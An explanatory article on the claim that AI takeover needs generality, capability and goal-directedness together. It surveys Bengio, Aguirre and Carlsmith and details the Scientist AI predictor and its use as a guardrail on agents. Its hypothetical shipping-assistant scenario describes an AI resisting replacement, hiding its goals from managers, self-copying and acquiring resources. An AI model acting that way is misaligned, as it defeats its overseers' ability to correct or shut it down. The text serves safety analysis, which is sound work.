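# The claim that AI takeover requires generality, capability and goal-directedness together

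## Takeover, agents and the three properties

In AI safety, the conjunctive claim is that an AI system could take control from people only if it combined generality, capability and goal-directedness. If this is right, engineers could build very powerful AI safely by leaving out one of the three, however much the system had of the other two. Several proposals rest on reasoning of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a legal scheme under which developers would face the strictest liability for systems with all three of a similar set of properties, and lighter liability for systems missing one.

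In practice, the question arises when a developer claims that a powerful system poses no takeover risk because it lacks one of the three properties. The developer might say, for example, that the system answers questions but pursues no goals, or that it designs proteins and can do nothing else. To accept this argument, a regulator, customer or colleague needs to find that the property really is absent, that its absence is enough to prevent takeover, and that it will stay absent once people use and modify the system.

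### AI takeover and loss of control

AI takeover means that an AI system, or several acting together, gains power over people that people cannot take back. An example would be a system that copies itself onto computers its operators cannot reach, acquires money and infrastructure, and uses them to stop anyone from switching it off.

Loss of control is a wider term than takeover. It covers every case in which people can no longer direct or correct AI systems, whether or not any system set out to cause it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that over 100 experts helped to produce, separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for important decisions until they can no longer oversee them. For example, a ministry would lose control passively if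 it let an AI system set benefit payments for ten years and no longer employed anyone who could check the sums, even if the system only calculated the payments.

Some losses of control are neither passive nor takeovers. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) review only systems that seek power, but note that people could also lose control of a system that is unpredictable and has no goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

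The term also covers very different amounts of harm. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition in the literature and sorted its scenarios by how badly they affect people and how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is very damaging and hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. Takeover fits this scale a little awkwardly because it is permanent by definition, but people might survive it.

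### Agents and their properties

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. A program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, issues a refund and checks that the money arrived is an agent. If it only drafts a reply for a clerk to send, it is barely an agent, if it is one at all.

Goal-directedness means preferring some states of the world to others and choosing outputs to bring them about. It requires no feelings. Bengio and colleagues describe it as breaking a symmetry, because a goal-directed system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. Their smallest example is a classifier, such as a program that estimates from an X-ray the probability that a bone is broken. If training rewards only accurate probabilities, the classifier has no preference between "broken" and "intact". If its designers count one answer double,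 it favours that answer for a reason unrelated to the X-ray, which is a preference in a limited sense. It still does not choose outputs to bring about broken bones, so it does not meet the full definition. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, and a small amount does not necessarily matter for takeover.

Generality is the range of different tasks and subjects a system can handle, including ones outside its training. A chatbot that translates a contract, repairs a spreadsheet and explains a biopsy result is much more general than a program that only identifies birds from photographs. The basic training of language models, the programs behind chatbots, consists of one task, predicting text. Aguirre argues that doing this well takes many different abilities, so the training produces a surprisingly general system. Aguirre therefore considers it misleading to call language models narrow, as some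 people do.

Capability, which Bengio and Aguirre both call "intelligence", is how well a system performs the tasks it can handle. Two translation programs that cover the same forty languages, one clumsily and the other at a professional standard, differ in capability but not in generality. For takeover, some tasks matter far more than others. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Hacking might be one of these tasks, unlike chess.

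Affordances are the actions open to a system, and so the effects it can have on the world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on anything. Most people with the condition can still move their eyes, however, and one French patient dictated a book by blinking, so even a very limited means of communication can be enough to have an effect. Similarly, an AI system whose only output is text can affect the world through the people who read it. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions, which are the authorisations a system has to use them. An office assistant connected to payment software has the affordance of paying people, even if the rules require a manager's approval first.

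Sources differ on the three properties. Bengio and colleagues list affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, while Aguirre lists autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre uses "autonomy" to mean independence of action. It overlaps with goal-directedness, but an assistant that works towards a goal and asks permission at every step has little autonomy, while a backup script that runs unattended every night has some autonomy and hardly any goal-directedness.

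A scaffold is software that feeds inputs to a model, carries out its outputs and can run it in a loop. To book a flight, for example, the scaffold gives the model a text containing the goal and a request for the next action. The model outputs a search query. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text and gives it back to the model, repeating this process until the model outputs that the booking is complete. The model only turns one text into another, but together the model and scaffold observe, act and pursue a goal. Anyone assessing a system therefore has to look for the three properties in the combination.

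An instrumental goal is a goal pursued because it helps with almost any other goal. A system tasked with keeping a warehouse stocked cannot do so after someone switches it off, so staying on helps with the task, even though nobody told it to stay on. More money, computing power and knowledge help in the same way. This is the usual explanation of how a system with a harmless task could come to seek power.

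### Three systems that each lack one property

| System | Generality | Capability | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very low | Far above any human at chess | Yes: it prefers winning to losing |
| Large language model trained only to predict text | High | High on many subjects | No |
| Early general assistant run in a loop | High | Low on anything long | Yes: it works towards the user's goal |

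A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best prospects. This is a pure form of goal-directed behaviour, and no human can match the engine at chess. But its goal and everything it can take into account concern only positions on a board. If a spectator reached for the power cable, the engine could not detect the threat, and no legal move would stop it. More computing power would improve the engine's chess without removing this limitation.

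The language model has the opposite profile. Training adjusts it to predict the next word in human writing. It can continue a recipe or a dictator's speech, and it has no preference about what happens in the world as a result. Bengio and colleagues therefore class such a model as not goal-directed. They add that developers typically then train it to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly, and that this does introduce goal-directedness. Most chatbots in public use have had that further training, so a developer who calls one "just a language model" may be describing only the first stage of its training.

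AutoGPT, a program from 2023, is an example of the early assistant. A user typed in a goal, and a scaffold had a language model divide it into steps and carry them out in order. It accepted almost any kind of goal but often got stuck, partly because the chance of failure grows with each step. Aguirre points out that a task of 20 steps needs about 97 percent reliability at each step to succeed even half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). At 90 percent per step, it succeeds only 12 percent of the time. At the start of 2025, according to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, the programming tasks that agents could complete reliably were still ones that would take a person under ten minutes. Nobody designed these assistants to have low capability, and putting a better model in the same scaffold removes that limitation.

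### The logical form of the claim

Let T stand for takeover, and G, C and D for generality, capability and goal-directedness. The conjunctive claim is then:

T → (G ∧ C ∧ D)

That is, if a takeover happens, the system behind it had all three properties. It follows that if any one is absent, there is no takeover:

(¬G ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬D) → ¬T

The inference is valid, so any doubt must be about its premises. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the property is absent, 90 percent sure that its absence is enough to prevent a takeover, and 90 percent sure that the absence will last. If the three doubts are independent, the assessor can be only about 73 percent sure that the whole argument holds. The remaining 27 percent is the probability that the argument fails to rule out a takeover, not the probability that one happens. If the argument does fail, safety depends on something else.

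In the formula, each property is either present or absent, but all three come in degrees. A more careful version would be that takeover requires at least a certain level of each. Nobody knows these levels; Bengio and colleagues write in the safety report that experts disagree about which capabilities a loss of control would take, and how much of them. The levels may also depend on one another. For example, a very capable system might need less generality. In that case, an assessor can't judge whether a system's level of one property is too low for takeover without looking at the other two.

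Several AI systems might take over together, so the claim has to apply to the group. A group can have all three properties even if each member lacks one, just as a scaffold can give a system a goal that its model lacks.

The claim can seem plausible partly because of how terms are defined. The safety report defines loss of control as something that happens with general-purpose AI systems, which makes generality necessary by definition. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, also by Carlsmith, counts a system as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over, which makes goal-directedness necessary in the same way. Both definitions are sensible ways to set a subject's limits, but they don't help in assessing a real system, which could cause a disaster that falls outside them. The definition of takeover used here, power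 that people cannot take back, includes neither generality nor goals, so anyone who thinks they are necessary has to give reasons.

The claim also doesn't imply its converse, that a system with all three properties will take over. Ordinary adults have all three, and hardly any of them try to take over the world. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith argues that an agent also needs an incentive, meaning that its best plan for seizing power has to look better to it than its best alternative, given the chance of success, how bad failure would be and what it would have to do along the way. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers but not have time to hack into them. Bengio and colleagues include an external condition in the safety report, that people must deploy the system somewhere it has, or can gain, the access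 it would need.

Such conditions offer less protection as capability grows. Carlsmith notes that if a system could take over very easily and by many routes, it would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a route that avoided whatever its training had made it unwilling to do. Even a slight advantage from being in charge might then be enough to motivate a takeover.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as "increasingly autonomous, capable, and widely applicable", and the leading systems of late 2026 increasingly combine generality, capability and goal-directedness. The claim that takeover requires all three therefore offers little reassurance about those systems, and matters mainly for what developers might build instead.

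## Why each property is said to be necessary

The two fullest statements of the claim appeared within weeks of each other in early 2025. Intelligence is the only property they share. Bengio and colleagues add affordances and goal-directedness, and Aguirre adds autonomy and generality. Other authors have their own lists, and a design can lack a property on one list but have every property on another.

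### The lists and where they come from

Bengio and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge, and they do not count breadth as a separate property. In their account, a narrow system is one whose intelligence covers a small range, for example because its designers trained it on limited data for one task.

The paper states its conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. It says that removing one property eliminates agency altogether, but that follows from its definition, which counts a system as agentic only if it has all three. On danger, it says that removing any one property would mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk", without naming the remaining categories. It is more cautious still about narrow agents, saying that some risk remains and that people might operate such agents safely if the limits on them make that risk small enough.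 The paper therefore does not claim that a narrow agent cannot take over.

The paper credits the idea to two talks. Krueger (2024), an AI researcher then at Cambridge, gave one at a workshop on safe and trustworthy agents at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Scientist AI*, a set of notes on lectures that Bengio gave in 2025, reports second-hand that Krueger's three properties were intelligence, affordances and "self" (internal goals and intentions), and that any two of them were safe together. The notes also warn that even slight affordances can make a question-answering system dangerous if it has goals.

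Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, gave the other talk in Paris in February 2025, and Alexander Hurst reported on it in *The Guardian*. Tegmark set out a list again in Lisbon that November. According to *The 95% AI*, Web Summit's AI-generated summary of the Lisbon talk, the list was domain intelligence, generality and autonomy. Tegmark reportedly considered tools with one or two of these controllable, and the examples were self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures.

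This list is nearly the same as Aguirre's, and Tegmark and Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues also drew on Tegmark, so the agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

Aguirre introduced the three properties to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that has all of them at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre argues that this combination makes people effective, so a system with all three could replace people wholesale. Replacing people at work is not the same as a takeover, but Aguirre expects it to lead to one. Aguirre considers tools that lack one of the properties safe only if engineers keep them controllable to a degree that matches their capability.

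Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI has a third list: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. Bengio and colleagues do not list awareness separately because they think it often results from their three properties together. A system needs affordances to observe its place in the world, a persistent state to keep pursuing a goal, and intelligence to relate its observations to that goal. On Carlsmith's list, a system might also be made safer by letting it plan but keeping it ignorant of its own situation. Carlsmith uses the three properties to define which systems his argument covers, so systems that lack one of them are not necessarily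 safe.

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith breaks these properties into smaller conditions. Besides the incentive to seek power, there are four conditions on a system's agency and two on its motivation:

- It can search for plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out.
- Planning really does drive its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model might be able to write a good plan without its outputs following from one.
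- Its behaviour is coherent enough that it carries out the plan it chose and does not drift into something else.
- Its search for plans includes one that involves seizing power.
- It cares, at least a little, about causing certain outcomes in the world.
- It cares about them over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.

Carlsmith offers these as conditions for the typical kind of power-seeking, in which a system wants power as a means to something else. They don't cover every way of losing control. A developer could intervene on any of them, for instance by shortening the period a system cares about. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the conditions, because a good assistant has to plan, follow through and aim at results. Whether systems will need to care about a long period is less certain, since many useful tasks take only hours or days, but a task like "help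 this company grow over the next five years" would require it.

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which introduced comprehensive AI services, contains no list of this kind. Drexler argues that general ability can belong to a large collection of services that each do bounded tasks, so people could have the benefits of very capable AI without building a single general agent. That argument is about what people need to build to get those benefits, not what a takeover would require. He also argues that a well-prepared world could withstand a superintelligent agent with bad goals, in which case even all three properties together might not be enough for a takeover. Carlsmith, however, says that if someone builds an agent out of modular parts, the conditions apply to the agent as a whole.

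| Author | Properties listed | Design | What the design does to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Intelligence, affordances, goal-directedness | Scientist AI | Removes goal-directedness, limits affordances, keeps intelligence |
| Bengio and colleagues | The same | Narrow agent | Limits intelligence and often affordances, keeps goal-directedness |
| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality, intelligence | Tool AI | Limits at least one and adds human control |
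| Carlsmith (2021) | Advanced capability, agentic planning, strategic awareness | None | |
| Drexler | No list | Comprehensive AI services | Keeps general ability in the collection, limits each service's task, resources and time |

Some lists have fewer or more properties. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk given two months after the paper, reduced the requirements to intention and capability. He thought it unlikely that anyone would stop capability from growing, which left intention for researchers to change. Uuk and colleagues took eight properties from published threat models, including persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception and the ability to replicate. Generality is not one of the eight. They treat it as one part of agency, alongside autonomy and goal complexity. They call the eight "necessary" in one place and describe them as contributing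 to loss of control in another. The difference matters because a system could lack a property that only contributes and still escape control.

### What a takeover would involve

Bengio and colleagues outline a takeover in which a system plans, gathers resources and skills, gains influence over society, and finally disempowers people. They warn that nobody could predict the exact moves, just as nobody can predict how a chess engine will win. But the argument for necessity assumes only that any takeover would require certain actions, and that a system lacking one of the properties couldn't carry them out.

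In a hypothetical case, a shipping company puts an AI assistant in charge of cutting its costs over five years. The assistant can use email, the company's accounts and rented computers. In the second year, the managers decide to replace it.

To resist, the assistant needs a reason. If it prefers low costs for the company in the future and expects its replacement to do a worse job, staying in place serves that preference. The preference has to extend past the date of the replacement, because an assistant that cared only about this afternoon's invoices would gain nothing by fighting a decision that takes effect next month. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the "self" in self-preservation could be a set of goals rather than the program itself, in which case a system might copy itself, or help build an improved successor, provided they shared those goals. A system with no preferences about the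 world would have no such reason to resist, however much it knew about the managers' plans.

But machines can do harm without a reason, so proponents also need to explain why a takeover could not happen by accident. In the 2025 talk, Bengio argued that a mistake by an AI system might kill someone, but that getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long period, perhaps by many systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a statistical argument. It suggests that intention can be recognised when a system reliably produces an outcome that aimless behaviour would almost never reach.

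A hypothetical calculation illustrates why goal-directedness is said to be necessary. Suppose a takeover needs 20 moves, and a system without goals has a one-in-ten chance of making each one by chance. If the moves are independent, the probability that it makes all 20 is 10^-20. A system that chooses its moves because they lead to a takeover could be far more likely to succeed.

The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If one false belief causes all 20 errors, they may occur together, and the whole sequence is then about as likely as that belief. The argument also shows only that something has to select the moves, which could be a person with a plan or competition that rewards companies for giving AI more control. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude both deliberate misuse and uncoordinated mistakes from their safety result. Within those limits, this is a good argument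 that an AI system needs goals to bring about a takeover itself.

Next, the assistant has to work out that a replacement is coming, who will make the decision and what would alarm them. If it objected, the managers might bring the date forward. Bengio and colleagues argue that a self-preserving system weaker than its overseers would do best to hide its goals and appear cooperative until it could act. This requires a fairly good idea of what the overseers believe. The system also has to think of seizing power. Carlsmith notes that its search might miss a plan it would have preferred to all the others.

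Proponents think that narrow systems would fail to take over. AlphaFold contains a lot of information about proteins but has no model of the people who run the laboratory, so it could not form a plan to deceive them. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely that such systems have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

Strictly, though, the assistant at this point needs knowledge of people, organisations and its own position. General systems tend to have this knowledge because they learn from text on almost every subject, but a narrow system could have it too. A program built only to negotiate contracts would need detailed knowledge of how people bluff. Bengio and colleagues allow for this possibility, saying that developers should choose a narrow system's field so that it has no expertise in areas that would help it escape, such as persuasion and hacking. Their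 strong assurances apply to systems chosen in this way. An assessor who is told that a system is narrow therefore needs to ask which field it covers.

The assistant would then need computers that the managers cannot switch off, money to pay for them and people to do physical work. Bengio and colleagues write that a rogue system could get these by breaking into cryptocurrency wallets, copying itself to machines across the internet, paying people and companies to carry out tasks, or winning over the head of a government or corporation, whose subordinates would then follow orders. They note that it would also depend on human industry for energy and hardware until robots are as dexterous and common as people.

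The main reason for thinking that generality is necessary is that a takeover involves tasks that have little in common, and failing at one can undo success at another. For example, an AI assistant that steals a million dollars but cannot persuade anyone to rent it a computer still depends on the machines its managers control. Training across many fields helps with such varied tasks because a system can reason by analogy from one field to another. Bengio and colleagues add that general systems sometimes combine knowledge from different fields to acquire skills that nobody trained them for.

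A system could make up for a lack of skills, however. With money it could hire lawyers and engineers, and if it programmed well enough, it could write a more general successor. Bengio and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a narrow system might create more capable versions of itself, or that several narrow agents with complementary skills might collude. A system could also gain affordances, most of all through internet access, since even the head of an organisation can now do the entire job remotely.

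Finally, the assistant would have to survive the human response. Once people noticed, they could freeze its accounts, cut off its computers, arrest its accomplices and set other AI systems to find its copies. A system of modest ability would probably lose, even if it had clear goals and broad knowledge, so capability is said to be necessary. Capability also affects whether a system makes the attempt. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking the company's payment system, with about an even chance of success, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. For most people this is a bad bet, but it becomes more tempting as the chance of success rises. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues expect that a bargain between people and a self-preserving AI system would probably last only until the system was able to win.

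The capability needed for a takeover depends on the defenders. In some fields attack is much easier than defence. Bengio and colleagues argue that if an AI system released an engineered virus, friendly AI systems might design a vaccine quickly, but testing, making and distributing it would still take months or years. Drexler's argument about a well-prepared world suggests, by contrast, that strong defences would raise the capability a takeover requires. If both are right, a system too weak to take over one year could be strong enough the next only because the defences had become worse.

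Goal-directedness is the best supported of the three properties, at least for a takeover that the AI system itself brings about. The need for capability is also hard to dispute, but the case for generality is weaker. A takeover seems to require certain skills that bring power, and a system that is not general might have those skills, buy them, or find partners that have them.

### Properties that come in degrees

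These arguments are about systems that entirely lack a property. A system with no model of people cannot deceive them on purpose, and a system with no goals has no reason to resist being switched off. Most real designs reduce a property without removing it, and the arguments give little idea of how far a developer would have to reduce it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that removing one property is enough to prevent takeover, but they restrict two in Scientist AI because agency comes in degrees and safety measures need redundancy. Limiting the system's affordances would add little if they could be certain they had removed every trace of a goal.

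A simple model shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the danger from a system were proportional to the product of its generality, capability and goal-directedness:

danger ∝ G × C × D

If danger is the product of generality, capability and goal-directedness, it is zero whenever any of the three is zero, as the conjunctive claim says. But if a developer cuts goal-directedness to a fifth of its former level and the next version of the system is five times as capable, the danger returns to its original level. Nobody has shown that danger follows this formula, or even has units in which to measure the three properties. The model shows only that someone can accept the claim about total absence and still have no reason to trust a partial reduction. The evidence doesn't settle how the properties combine either. Uuk and colleagues assessed the studies of their eight properties one property at a time,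 and they list the lack of a model of the properties' joint effect as a limitation.

Aguirre's definitions have the same difficulty. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, grades general-purpose systems by level. An "expert-competitive" system performs most tasks as well as a human expert and has "significant but limited autonomy". Only the next level, full AGI, does roughly all intellectual work autonomously at or beyond expert level. An expert-competitive system therefore has a good deal of all three properties but is not full AGI. The argument about the shipping assistant doesn't show that such a system would fail. The assistant needs enough knowledge to deceive its managers and enough skill to get away, which might be less than the best human experts have.

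*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, an online essay, argues that AI systems could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent or pursuing their goals perfectly. It claims that the goal-directedness and general capability they need to do large and difficult tasks for people are already enough, if their goals are wrong. If so, developers cannot make an agent safe by reducing these properties and still use it for such tasks. Carlsmith is more optimistic, and thinks people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that do not meet the conditions for seeking power. The two views are compatible if most useful work does not involve such difficult tasks, so the share that does is a central question for anyone who hopes to replace general agents with something safer.

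An assessor also has to settle on a list before looking at a design, because otherwise the developer can choose whichever list the design passes. For example, an agent that is far better than any person at breaking into computers but can do little else is outside the dangerous combination on Aguirre's list, because it lacks generality. Carlsmith's 2021 list requires superiority only at some set of tasks that bring power, so the same agent would have all three of his properties if it also planned and understood what power over people would do for it. Bengio and colleagues' assurances about narrow systems would not cover this agent, because hacking is one of the fields they exclude.

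The result is different for an assistant that has broad knowledge and long-term goals but must ask permission before every action. Its autonomy is low, so Aguirre could count it as a tool. But it still has goals and intelligence, and it can influence people through its requests for permission, so Bengio and colleagues would have to decide whether its affordances were small enough. Carlsmith's list gives no reason for reassurance if the assistant is highly capable and understands its situation.

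The lists can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose a company lets a general predictive model with no goals run its power stations unattended, using software that acts on the model's forecasts of demand. If the whole system has no goals, it lacks a property that Bengio and colleagues consider necessary, but it could still have high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which would put it in Aguirre's most dangerous category. An assessor using Bengio and colleagues' list would still have to check that the software does not add a goal, such as keeping costs down.

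## Removing goal-directedness by training a system only to predict

Scientist AI is a design for a system that is general and highly capable but has no goals. It is modelled on an idealised theoretical scientist, who works out how the world behaves and answers questions about it without trying to change it. Bengio and colleagues proposed the design in February 2025. Four months later Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025).

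The design rests on the idea that a system can predict outcomes without preferring any of them. A weather model, for example, can forecast a flood accurately without any tendency to cause or prevent one. Bengio and colleagues want to extend this to every kind of question, including what people and AI agents will do. They argue that a system can model a liar accurately without lying itself.

### From data to theories to answers

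The design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that might explain a set of observations. Each theory is a group of statements, in ordinary or formal language, linked by cause and effect. For example, if the tap water on one street turns brown, one theory might be that firefighters opened a hydrant and the sudden flow stirred up rust in the pipe. Another might be that heavy rain washed soil into the reservoir.

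The world model keeps both theories and gives each a weight, called its posterior probability. The 2025 proposal contains no equations, but its description matches a standard one from Bayesian statistics:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

T is a theory and D is the data. P(D | T), the likelihood, is the probability of these data if the theory is true. P(T), the prior, is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each theory's weight by the total for all theories makes the weights add up to one.

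The prior favours simple theories:

P(T) ∝ 2^(−L(T))

L(T) is the length in bits of the theory T when it is written in some chosen language. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. The choice of language matters because an idea that takes one word in one language might take a paragraph in another. Bengio and colleagues do not specify which language to use.

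Suppose the hydrant theory is two bits shorter than the reservoir theory, which makes its prior four times as large. Suppose also that brown water on only one street is five times as likely if a hydrant is the cause. The hydrant theory is then 20 times as probable as the reservoir theory. If there are no other theories, their posterior probabilities are about 95 and 5 percent.

The inference machine takes a question X, including any context, and a possible answer Y, and outputs the probability of Y. The correct value is an average over all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

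P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Σ_T means "add up over all theories". (If the question itself contains evidence about which theory is right, the weights must account for it too.) Suppose someone asks whether the water will be clear tomorrow, and the probability is 90 percent on the hydrant theory and 20 percent on the reservoir theory. The weighted average is about 87 percent.

Most interesting questions involve far too many theories to compute this sum exactly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass. Estimating the probability that the grass is wet if it is raining is easy, but estimating the probability that it is raining if the grass is wet requires considering every other possible cause, such as snow or a sprinkler. They therefore propose training a neural network to approximate the answers. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and each answer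 then takes little computation.

The world model can generate as many invented cases for this training as the available computers allow. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. Playing well takes a large neural network, but that network can train on games generated from the rules. The researchers expect a description of how the world works to be similarly short compared with all the answers that follow from it, so the system should need less real data than a language model. They acknowledge, however, that programmers know the rules of Go exactly, and that this kind of method has generally worked less well where the system had to learn the rules.

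The world model is also a neural network. One way to train it is with generative flow networks, a method that teaches a network to produce each possible object with probability proportional to a score. If the score is likelihood times prior, the network produces theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Ordinary training does not require this, so when two theories fit the data equally well, a network can put all its weight on one of them without being penalized.

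### How the design should keep goals out

Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data with a fixed measure of success. Training would change only the network's parameters, bringing its probabilities closer to the correct ones. Nothing that happens after someone reads an answer would affect the score. Chatbots, by contrast, usually get further training based on people's ratings of their answers. Flattery can earn high ratings, so this training can reward a chatbot for influencing people.

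Language models can also pick up goals from the text they imitate, because people write to persuade, to sell and to excuse themselves. Scientist AI should instead explain why people wrote what they did. If an engineer's report contains the sentence "this bridge is safe", Scientist AI should treat it only as evidence that the engineer wrote those words. The engineer may have written them because the bridge is safe, or because they were afraid of losing a contract. A user can then ask for the probability that the bridge is safe, which differs from the probability that an engineer would call it safe.

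The prior and the data also determine one correct probability for each question. A system that outputs this probability cannot choose a different answer for the sake of its effects. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible. Its probability is zero divided by zero, so any answer would satisfy the training objective. Bengio and colleagues therefore want the system to reject contradictory questions, and to reject questions with an extremely improbable premise if the answer could cause harm.

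Finally, Scientist AI keeps no memory of earlier questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. The shipping assistant described earlier needed to keep a goal for years and remember how far its plan had progressed. Scientist AI could not do this unless outside software fed its answers into later questions, which would make it part of an agent.

The example of the X-ray classifier shows how fine the line between prediction and preference can be. Let p be the proportion of X-rays of a certain kind that show a broken bone, and q the probability that the classifier outputs for them. Training with the usual score, the log likelihood, minimises:

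−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = p, so the classifier outputs the true proportion. If the designers count broken bones double, training minimises:

−2p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The lowest point is now q = 2p / (1 + p). If 20 percent of such X-rays show a break, the first classifier outputs 20 percent and the second 33 percent. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two because the first objective follows from the observations alone, while the second depends on an arbitrary choice. The designers could just as well have doubled the weight of intact bones.

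A hospital might have a good reason for the double weight, since missing a break can do more harm than an unnecessary plaster cast. Doctors using a pure predictor would apply that judgement after receiving the probability, for example by treating everyone above 10 percent. Their preference would still affect patients, but through a written rule that other people could inspect and change.

### What the design keeps and what it limits

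Scientist AI is still intelligent, and it is still general because it can take questions on any subject. Its safety therefore depends heavily on the absence of goals. If goals did arise, the system would already have broad knowledge and great skill at reasoning.

Scientific research is one of the main uses that Bengio and colleagues have in mind. A system without goals of its own could help choose experiments, even though this looks like a task for an agent. They propose ranking experiments by how much the result is expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories. If two theories are equally probable, an experiment that always reveals the true one provides one bit of information, and one that gives the same result either way provides none. In the case of the brown water, filtering a sample to see whether it contains rust or soil would be informative, while taking its temperature would not.

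To estimate an experiment's value, the system would draw a theory from the posterior, generate a result that the theory makes likely, and repeat this for many theories. People would then run the chosen experiment and add the real result to the data. A separate check would screen out dangerous or unethical experiments.

The limit on affordances is less clear than the removal of goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system's affordances are minimal because it can only output probabilities and cannot choose which ones. But people act on probabilities, and a high enough probability of disaster could lead a government to evacuate a city. The design therefore limits the system's freedom to choose its effects much more than the size of those effects.

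That freedom is also small only if training has succeeded. A badly trained network could output systematically wrong numbers that push its users in one direction. Failed training could therefore weaken both safeguards, the absence of goals and the limit on affordances. The network could still output only a single number, because ordinary software enforces that restriction.

### Checking an agent's actions

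Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail that checks another AI system's actions before they take effect. This would be useful even if companies kept building agents, since the guardrail could block the agents' most dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. For example, a rule against cutting off customers' electricity might or might not cover a planned two-minute interruption. If both readings are plausible, the guardrail has to take the stricter one into account.

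*AI Safety* (2026) uses the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose the patch is for the computers that control an electricity network, and the harm to avoid is a blackout. Two theories fit the company's records equally well. On one, the backup controllers need a timing signal that the patch removes, and the probability of a blackout is 0.4. On the other, they don't need it, and the probability is 0. The average is:

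0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2

The company has set a threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that commits to one theory would output either 0.4 or 0. If it happened to commit to the harmless theory, it would output 0 and let the patch through, even though the evidence for the dangerous theory was just as good.

With this threshold, the guardrail blocks the patch unless the probability of the dangerous theory is below 2.5 percent. Suppose engineers remove the timing signal from a spare controller and it runs normally, a result that is 50 times as likely under the harmless theory as under the dangerous one. The probability of the dangerous theory then falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent. This lowers the estimated probability of a blackout to about 0.8 percent, so the guardrail allows the patch.

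The neural network only approximates these probabilities, so Bengio and colleagues propose also estimating its error and using a stricter threshold when the error might be large. For example, an estimate of 0.008 is not reassuring if the true value could easily be 0.03.

A series of actions can be risky overall even if each action stays below a low risk threshold. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9 percent chance of causing a disaster, each action passes a 1 percent threshold, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 60 percent. In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues require developers to check the risk of the whole series separately. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget and dividing it between the actions.

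Their version of the guardrail also compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It uses log-odds, defined as logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α:

logit(probability of harm if released) − logit(probability of harm if withheld) ≥ α

For the patch, this would give an increase of about 5.5 if the risk of a blackout without it is 0.001. If hackers are already exploiting the flaw that the patch repairs, and the risk without the patch is 0.1, the increase is only about 0.8. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice, and say that cases where doing nothing is dangerous need a separate analysis. Many decisions in medicine and emergency response are such cases.

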